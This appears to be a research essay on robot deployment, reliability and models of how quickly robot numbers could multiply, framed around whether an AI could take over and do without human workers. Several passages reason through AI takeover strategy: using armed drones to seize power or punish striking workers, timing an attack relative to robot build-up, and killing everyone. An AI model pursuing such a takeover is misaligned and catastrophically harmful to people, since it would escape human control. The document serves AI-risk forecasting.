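In November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a robot-control model it had tested at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes fifteen of Leju's Kuavo humanoids loading parts at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. A wheeled humanoid called HMND 01 moved storage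 boxes for more than eight hours at a Siemens electronics factory, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026).

Rivière and Denain describe three more cases. At the battery maker CATL, humanoids plug connectors into battery packs. Amazon's Vulcan, a stationary arm, moves goods in and out of storage. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt.

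| Robot and job | Success rate | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, sorting brackets | 96% | Not reported | Not reported, though the robot corrected gaps by itself |
| Kuavo, loading bearing parts | Above 98% | 35 to 40 seconds a part, against about 15 for a skilled worker | Engineers keep refining its training data |
| HMND 01, moving boxes | Above 90% | 60 moves an hour | Not reported |
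| CATL's humanoids, plugging in connectors | 99% | Same as a person | Not reported |
| Vulcan, storing and picking goods | Over 99% | Close to a person's | A person deals with items it can't handle |
| Stretch, unloading boxes | Over 99% | Apparently faster than a person | An employee brings it to the right place |

The success rates for Vulcan and Stretch are an outside estimate for this kind of warehouse work. Rivière and Denain based it on interviews with roboticists and think the true figure may be as high as 99.9%. The other success rates come from the companies involved.

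Robots with these success rates still fail often. A Kuavo that takes 37 seconds per part and fails 2% of the time will fail about twice an hour. A robot that handles 300 parcels an hour will fail three times an hour at 99% reliability, and about once every three hours at 99.9%. In a staffed warehouse, a worker walks over and frees the stuck box. An AI operating without people would need to know how often workers have to step in and whether another robot could do the same job, but companies seldom report either.

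CATL's claim is the most surprising, because its connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag. If it is accurate, robots can already do something close to plugging in a server cable, at least when the port is easy to reach and the battery packs are all alike. But City News Service reports that humanoids are at least eight years away from assembling wiring harnesses in car factories. Both could be right, because a harness is a bundle of branching cables that somebody has to route through the car, which is much harder than pushing in one connector.

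### Slow robots and long shifts

Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, one of China's leading humanoid makers, admits its Walker S2 achieves only 30 to 50% of a human worker's productivity. This figure is more believable than most company figures because it is unflattering. The shortfall matters less than it seems to, because a robot can work much longer shifts than a person. However, people still have to change the Walker S2's hands or tools between tasks.

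UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027. It announced a successor, the Walker S3, in November 2026. *Представлен UBTech Walker S3* (2026), a Russian report on the launch, mentions a 22% improvement in the accuracy of the robot's hand but gives no new comparison with a worker.

Other robots are closer to human speed. Eight AgiBot robots that test tablet computers in Nanchang reach 80 to 90% of human efficiency, according to project managers cited in *China’s embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor* (Chi, 2026). *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a robot that tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. These figures compare the robot's best time with the worker's usual one, so the robot's real advantage is probably smaller.

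A robot can make up for being slow only by working long shifts, and the Kuavo humanoids apparently haven't. After a year at ZhaoFeng, they had run for around 1,000 hours and finished over 60,000 parts. The 1,000 hours must be the group's total, because otherwise each robot would have loaded only about four parts an hour. A full-time employee works nearly 2,000 hours a year, so all the Kuavos together worked about half as many hours as one person, at less than half the speed.

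### Why deployed robots look more capable than they are

When the Kuavos first arrived at ZhaoFeng, they couldn't hold the parts steadily. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps, with repeated adjustments to their grip and software, to learn to handle rings with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 mm. City News Service says success rates above 95% are feasible in a laboratory, but oil stains, changing light and people walking past made further training necessary in the factory. The 98% figure applies to the robots after all this work, on the parts they had practised with.

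Garment robots made by the Chinese company Aitu separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time. That is impressive for something so soft and slippery, but the figure covers one type of fabric and one category of product. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids can do individual steps well but can't run a whole production process without people.

Results from less carefully chosen tasks are much worse. In July 2026, Google DeepMind published tests of an earlier model on an Apollo humanoid with five-fingered hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 has since raised success rates on laboratory tasks by 30 to 100%, depending on the task. Even if it doubled the 36% success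 rate, the robot would still fail to screw in the bulb 28% of the time.

Newsbeast's *Πότε θα έρθει το πραγματικό «ChatGPT moment» στα ρομπότ* reports that during a public demonstration at a robot conference in Beijing in August 2026, a robot worked on folding a T-shirt for several minutes and stopped before finishing. Industry executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that humanoids still struggle when a task departs from programmed routines. A 98% success rate at loading bearings is therefore poor evidence that a robot could fix the machine that makes the bearings.

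Companies also publish selectively. A firm that tries a robot at ten jobs and keeps it only at the one where it works can report an excellent record from that job, and it has little reason to mention the nine where the robot failed.

The time it takes to prepare a robot for a new workstation may be falling quickly, however. AgiBot's first workstation took about four months to go live, while later copies took one to two weeks, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Copying a workstation is much easier than learning a different job, but an AI using a thousand robots for the same job would need to go through the long initial setup only once.

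### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number of industrial robots in operation at 5 million, twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. Most industrial robots follow scripted routines, such as welding the same joint on one car after another. An AI that gained access to these robots could send them new programs, but they would still be bolted to the floor, usually with a tool instead of a hand.

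Businesses also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to IFR (2026). Amazon has deployed over a million robots, though most have limited autonomy.

The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports IFR's figure of 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, excluding consumer and military robots. That is about one humanoid for every 85 industrial robots installed. City News Service puts Chinese humanoid shipments at about 18,000 in 2025 and expects 62,500 in 2026.

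Counts of humanoid robot shipments in 2026 differ widely. The research firm IDC found that China shipped more than 19,000 in the first half of the year, 77.9% of the world total (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 over the same six months (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, counted just over 38,000 worldwide in nine months (IT之家, *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). Different definitions of a humanoid may explain part of the gap, but tracking how close AI is to having enough robots will require better numbers.

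All the counts include many robots that don't do the kind of physical work an AI would need. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year. By contrast, IFR's secretary general said carmakers were running pilots with fewer than a hundred robots in a plant.

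Some manufacturers report much larger industrial deployments. Galaxy General told Chi that it had more than a thousand robots in the factories of companies such as Bosch, Toyota and SAIC. But in December 2026 Counterpoint still described the use of humanoids in manufacturing and warehouses as proof of concept, and expected clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

### Breakdowns, batteries and repair

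Timothy B. Lee's case against self-sufficient AI depends heavily on robots wearing out, which the records cover least. City News Service says the Kuavos' average time between failures has met the required standard, but doesn't say what that standard is. The AgiBot machines in Nanchang have reportedly logged more than 3,000 continuous hours. If each robot ran for that long without a serious fault, it lasted far longer than the few days Lee gives for prototypes. But testing a tablet puts little strain on a robot's motors, and the report doesn't mention repairs.

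UBTech says its Walker S3 can work for up to eight hours and has two batteries, each of which can be replaced in about 30 seconds while the robot keeps running. The robot has half as many screws as its predecessor and 66% fewer cable connections. Its arms and tools come off quickly, which UBTech says cuts the time needed to fix a fault by 76%.

A reduction that large would matter a great deal to an AI without people. In the earlier example of a robot that needed 20 hours of repairs after 100 hours of work, it would cut the repair time to about five hours. Replacing an arm gets the robot working again, but the AI would still need to mend the broken arm or have a supply of new ones. Each step that requires a person or a delicate hand would remain a possible bottleneck.

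UBTech hasn't published independent tests of the Walker S3's battery life or its durability under continuous industrial use, according to the Vietnamese report *Robot hình người UBTech Walker S3 làm việc tối đa 8 giờ*. The robot's stated working time of eight hours is also a maximum, and heavy lifting would shorten it.

Ordinary industrial arms seem to last much longer. IFR's totals imply that about 190,000 of them left service in 2025, roughly 4% of the stock, although IFR estimates retirements from an assumed working life instead of counting them. Technicians service these arms, which don't have to carry batteries or balance on two legs. So an AI might be able to rely on fixed machines for years while its mobile repair robots kept breaking. That would be a problem because the fixed machines can't repair one another.

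### From a working prototype to wide use

Lee also points to driverless cars and delivery robots as reasons to expect a long wait between a good prototype and millions of useful machines. Google started developing self-driving cars in 2009. In 2015, one of them drove a blind man around Austin with nobody else in the car. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week with roughly 1,500 cars, compared with more than 13,000 yellow taxis in New York alone.

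Starship Technologies, founded in 2014, makes small six-wheeled robots that deliver food along pavements. It began regular commercial deliveries in 2018, and seven years later it had a few thousand robots. Starship is a success story, since Rivière and Denain consider navigation the area where autonomous robots are furthest along commercially.

Starship's robots and Waymo's cars don't need fingers, because people do the manual work. Shop staff load Starship's robots and customers unload them. Waymo's passengers open their own doors, and in early 2026 the company was paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers had left open. Poor dexterity therefore can't explain the slow spread of these vehicles, and solving dexterity wouldn't by itself put robots everywhere.

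Better AI would have shortened some of the delay. Waymo spent much of its time teaching the software to handle rare situations and checking that it was safe. Google DeepMind now uses its language model Gemini 4 Argon to produce thousands of simulations from one real scene and to investigate why a robot failed. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that a model running on board a robot can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. Tools like these might reduce years of engineering work to months.

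Driverless cars still need factories to build them and depots to charge and clean them. Waymo also needed regulators and the public to accept cars without drivers. An AI that had already taken power could ignore regulators, run its robots at a loss and tolerate accidents that would bankrupt a taxi company. Waymo's history is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast companies will deploy robots before a takeover, but an AI would probably deploy them faster afterwards. But Waymo had paying customers and suppliers who wanted its business, and an AI that had seized power by force might have neither.

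### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

The drones used in the war in Ukraine have no hands but are among its deadliest weapons. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that they caused about 70% of casualties on both sides, according to a senior Ukrainian member of parliament. Ground robots carry supplies, bring back wounded soldiers and sometimes carry weapons. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions using only ground robots and drones, with no infantry. In July 2025, another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines.

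These two attacks are strong evidence that force doesn't require dexterity. A machine that can move and carry a weapon can kill people, block a road or make soldiers surrender. The attacks were small, though, and armies have reasons to advertise such successes.

People do almost everything else. They assemble the drones, often by hand in small workshops, and charge, arm and repair them. They load supplies onto the ground robots and lift the wounded off. They also steer most of these machines remotely, although software increasingly does part of the steering.

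AI could replace drone operators long before it could replace drone mechanics, because steering a drone doesn't require handling it. An AI that gained control of a large stock of armed drones could do enormous damage until the stock ran out. Many drones fly only once and the rest soon need fresh batteries, so people would have to keep replacing or recharging them. The AI would therefore need far fewer human helpers to seize power in a few days than to fight a long war.

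Armed drones would also let an AI punish workers who walked out, which it otherwise could not do. But the workers who charged and armed the drones could disable them.

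## Models of how fast robots could multiply

An AI that didn't want to depend on workers who could disable its drones would need robots to do those workers' jobs. Even if software could already make a robot do anything its body allowed, there would be far too few robots. City News Service's figures for Chinese shipments in 2025 and 2026 add up to about 80,000 humanoids, while Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI.

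Going from 80,000 robots to 10 million takes about seven doublings. That is about seven years if the number of robots doubles every year, or 42 if it doubles every six years. The exact target matters much less than the doubling time, since reaching 20 million would take only one more doubling.

### Robots that build robot factories

Making more robots now takes more factory workers. If robots could do all the work in the factories, and in the mines and power stations that supply them, each new robot would increase the capacity to build more. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. The machines would reproduce as a group, with some making parts for others, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

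Davidson and Hadshar expect this loop to start later than the one in which AI improves AI software. Physical jobs are more varied than AI research, and developers have much less data on how people do them. AI would probably start by directing human workers, who would still do the manual work.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the loop to run more slowly. A newly trained AI can run as millions of copies on existing chips, but manufacturing millions of humanoids would take years, even with a perfect design. They also think the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. An AI could therefore plan far better than people while it still had very few robot bodies, which is when it would most need human helpers.

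### Forethought's one-year estimate

According to Davidson and Hadshar, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Most of those robots were industrial arms, and factories bought them only as fast as they could use them, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast manufacturers could make robots that everybody wanted. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that speed in two ways, both assuming today's machinery and unlimited AI labour to operate it.

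One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. This estimate ignores the cost of human labour, but automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

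The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and did twice as much per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also gives an estimate of less than six months. But the $100,000 price is based on spreading the factory's cost over many years. If robots doubled every five months, manufacturers would have to build new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace paid engineers and managers. They give this method less weight. The method also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common.

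The paper's main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". Reaching 10 million robots would take 7 years if the number doubled every year, but 21 years if it doubled every three.

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots would multiply twice as fast if they and the machines behind them became twice as easy to make. Judging by other industries, they expect robots and these machines to become twice as easy to make after every one to five doublings. The table applies their range to the example, starting from a doubling time of one year.

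| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time from 80,000 to 10 million robots |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 7 years |
| 5 | 6 years |
| 3 (estimate for the whole US economy) | 4.75 years |
| 1 (an investment firm's estimate for robots) | 2 years |

The evidence for the last row is weak because the investment firm didn't provide its raw data. The calculation also treats all machinery alike. Davidson and Hadshar accept that growth would slow if one essential type, such as factory buildings, got cheaper more slowly than the rest.

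Extending the same curves much further gives absurd results. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids. With that many robots, the doubling time would be a few days, a few hours or, on the most aggressive assumptions, less than a second. Davidson and Hadshar prefer days or weeks as a limit, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Such speeds are therefore physically possible, but engineers may not be able to build machines that match them. People trying to stop a takeover would care more about the first few doublings than the last.

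### Binder's estimate from industrial data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets a similar answer by a more careful method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one owns.

To illustrate the method, suppose an economy has only one industry, in which machines worth $100 make $100 of goods a year. Materials and power use up $30 of this, and replacing worn-out machines takes $10. If the remaining $60 all goes into new machines that start work at once, the stock of machines doubles in about 14 months. If people consume $50 and leave only $10 for new machines, doubling takes nearly seven years. Present economies resemble the second case, partly because there would be nobody to operate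 the extra machines, a limit that robots would remove.

With many industries, each depends on the others. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which they can all grow together. Let *x* be the list of each industry's output. *A* gives the materials used up per unit of output, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment and buildings each industry needs. Steady growth at rate *g* then requires

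*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

All output goes into materials, replacement or growth, and people consume nothing. The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* that any mix of industries can achieve.

Binder's more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, puts this rate at 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours, which means the economy doubles in about 15 months. If equipment runs close to its maximum hours, the rate rises to 0.79 and the doubling time falls to less than 11 months. He assumes that AI and robots do every job and that no other technology improves. He thinks this makes his estimate conservative, because the 2017 figures include many costs of employing people. For example, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* notes that a mining company would no longer need to provide lunches, offices or vehicles with driver's cabs.

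He also assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, and writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth significantly. His technical figures suggest a larger effect. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present working hours rises from about 15 months to just over two years, so seven doublings would take more than 14 years instead of about nine. That is still very fast for an economy, but it gives people several more years to respond.

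People would also want some of the output. Binder calculates that if they consumed half of it, the economy would double every 20 months. An AI that had taken power could reinvest more than half, although it would have to feed any workers it still needed.

### Getting from today's economy to a robot economy

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy already organised for growth. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* calculates the fastest way to reorganise it for growth without people's consumption falling below its present level.

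Energy is the slowest essential industry to expand because power stations need so much equipment. Its output takes 4.3 years to double at present working hours, or 2.4 years if equipment runs around the clock. Adding a half-year construction delay and reinvesting only half of output lengthens the 2.4 years to 4.3. The next doubling takes only 2.3 years, because by then the economy makes much more of the machinery it needs.

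Robots multiply much faster than power stations in this model because there are so few robots at the start and they need only a small share of the economy's equipment. If factories run around the clock, there are more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The robot shortage would then mostly end in about four years, while electricity would limit growth for longer.

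The calculation assumes that the existing economy supplies steel, electricity and machine tools throughout. An AI that seized power violently at the start would disrupt those supplies, and one that killed everyone would lose the people who produce them. Binder's timetable therefore applies better to an AI that waits, or takes control without much fighting, than to one that attacks before the robots exist.

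### Car factories and AI 2027

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, considers robot production on its own. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 1,500 kg each, while a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If converted car factories could produce half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars, they would make nearly a billion robots a year. Todd thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years. He also estimates that increasing production a thousandfold would cut the price of a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000.

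Without the car factories, he expects growth to be much slower. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if production doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make this two to ten times faster. In the online discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Kokotajlo guesses that growth would be even faster, with production reaching a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

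Comparing cars with robots by weight is crude, because much of a car is simple metal and glass. One of Todd's readers objects that factories more often run short of parts than of floor space, and that a robot's joints must be made far more precisely than most of a car. The reader guesses that moving from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a robot build-up close to Kokotajlo's guess. In the scenario, superintelligent AI arrives at the end of 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive most regulations, and AI instructs human workers in building the factories. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million robots a month. The AI kills almost everyone in 2030, by which time it hardly needs human labour.

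The scenario's robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with people makes it grow faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. They also calculate that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tons, so it produces more than its own weight each year.

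But the comparison leaves out the weight of the steelworks, mines and parts suppliers that the factory depends on. Binder's tables include the equipment in those industries, so his yearly doubling is better evidence than the weight of a car factory. The scenario's robots also trade with people, so they multiply fastest while human workers are still cooperating.

### Gears, factories and past booms

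The limited supply of parts makes Todd's billion robots a year look much harder to reach. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many humanoids the world could make if every existing supplier sold only to robot makers. Cameras and batteries are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and existing production would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

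Dexterous hands would make this shortage worse. Denain and Rivière assume fairly simple hands in their figure and warn that very dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Existing suppliers may also be unable to make enough tiny gears for fingers. An AI might therefore get more useful work from many robots with grippers than from fewer robots with excellent hands.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The AI 2027 scenario reaches a million a month, near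 the top of this range, in one year instead of three.

However, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories and leave out robots building robots, so their estimate is a better guide to the first few years than to what would follow. It also suggests that the build-up would need few people relative to a whole economy. Factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, not counting the people who make the parts.

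Production of individual products has often grown as fast as these models require. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year. Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months, although it started from a tiny base and the robots are mostly for research or marketing. More established products have grown more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years. At that rate, reaching 10 million robots would take 14 years.

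No large industrial economy has ever doubled in a year. The world economy takes about 20 years to double, and fast-developing countries such as China have sometimes done it in less than a decade. The growth of a single product is weaker evidence than it looks, because its makers can take workers and steel from the rest of the economy, which is impossible when everything has to double together. Binder replies that no economy has ever been able to manufacture its workers. That is a good reason not to rely on past growth rates, but it also means that no past case confirms his estimate.

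### Mines, permits and chips

Critics of Forethought's estimate think the supply of raw materials would limit how fast robots could multiply. Finding and assessing a new deposit typically takes more than a decade, planning and permits take nearly two more years, and construction takes over two. Defenders reply that robot numbers could still double every year if each mine took three years to build. Robots could start building eight times as many mines as the economy currently needs, and the mines would be ready three years later, when the economy was eight times as large. This plan works if somebody has already found enough ore and starts building early enough. The argument is less convincing for the first few years, when there are few spare robots to dig.

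Binder's figures support the defenders on the cost of mining. He estimates that as the best deposits ran out, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per ton. Because mining makes up only about 1% of output, this hardly changes his growth rate. Oil is a greater problem, because building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

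Permits would slow companies but probably not an AI that had already taken power. Binder expects some country to allow rapid construction anyway, since it would become much richer than countries that didn't. Concrete would still take time to set, and ore would still have to be found and mined, so ignoring regulations would remove only part of the delay.

The difficulty of making computer chips may be a stronger objection. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggests that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be harder than doubling anything else. Binder replies that chipmaking needs only a small share of the economy's equipment, so investors could expand it early. But an input that accounts for little spending can still stop the whole expansion if it has no substitute. Binder acknowledges that his tables might not show such a bottleneck if it falls within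 a larger industry.

### Wear and replacement

Robots also have to replace the ones that break. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model humanoids as a population with births and deaths. Let *r* be the number of new robots that each existing robot helps to make in a year, and *δ* the fraction that retire in a year. The population can sustain its own growth only if

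(*r*/*δ*)*e*<sup>*Ka*</sup> > 1,

where *a* is the number of robots in billions and *K* measures how much more or less productive each one becomes as their number rises. If *K* is zero, each robot simply has to help make more than one replacement before it wears out.

Todd assumes a robot lasts three years. About a third of a population of one million such robots would wear out each year, so to double in a year they would have to build about 1.3 million new ones. If they lasted only one year, they would have to build 2 million. Short-lived robots might therefore keep an AI running but spend too much of their time replacing one another to multiply quickly.

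Zaccone and colleagues' baseline has a billion humanoids in 2050 and about 4 billion in 2100, far fewer than the number of people. This is weak evidence against fast growth, because the 2050 figure is a bank's forecast that they fed into the model. They then include robots that build robots. In one version, this adds 4% a year to growth from 2050, and humanoids match the number of people in about 2090. Growth of 4% alone would double the number of robots every 17 years. Even the version they call deliberately extreme adds about 20% a year from 2035, at least initially, which is much slower than Forethought's one-year doubling.

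### What if some jobs still need human hands?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-year doubling time by assuming that robots can already do every job in the chain, and Binder makes the same assumption. Todd also assumes that robots can replace human workers. Their estimates therefore suggest how long robots might remain scarce once they were dexterous enough to do the work, but can't show that dexterity isn't a bottleneck. Estimates of how long it takes to build a factory or make enough gears don't depend on robots being able to replace workers, although demand for the robots does.

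Binder argues that rapid growth doesn't require complete automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow about 20-fold before it ran out of people. He expects engineers to have automated the last task by then. This argument is reasonable if people can learn the remaining task quickly, but weaker if the task is repairing chipmaking machines, which an unemployed driver couldn't quickly learn to do.

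Jones and Tonetti, two economists who model automation, treat every task as essential. In their model, total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite, because the tasks that lag behind limit the total. Binder calculates that limit at 20 times today's production, which might be plenty for an AI that people still worked for. For an AI that had killed everyone, the limit would be zero, because nobody would be left to do the one task in twenty that robots couldn't do.

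*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates how much depends on when robots acquire these skills. In its numerical example, AI automates intellectual work after 11.5 years and physical work only after about 92. The gap follows from assumptions under which an hour of physical work needs about ten million times as much computation as an hour of intellectual work. Language models already control robot arms with far less computation than that implies, so the 92 years shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

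Binder thinks the wait would be short, because an AI that could do every remote job could also operate robots. He points to the remote manipulators people have used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. But those machines do chosen jobs with human technicians nearby, so they don't show that robots could maintain the whole industrial chain, including the robots themselves.

Timothy B. Lee's forecast is closer to these models than it first appears. In his conversation with Cotra, he allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Growing from 80,000 robots to 100 million takes just over ten doublings, so his forecast implies a doubling time of no more than about two years. He agrees with Cotra that growth is fairly predictable once manufacturing has begun to scale up, but disagrees mainly about when anyone will have a good prototype.
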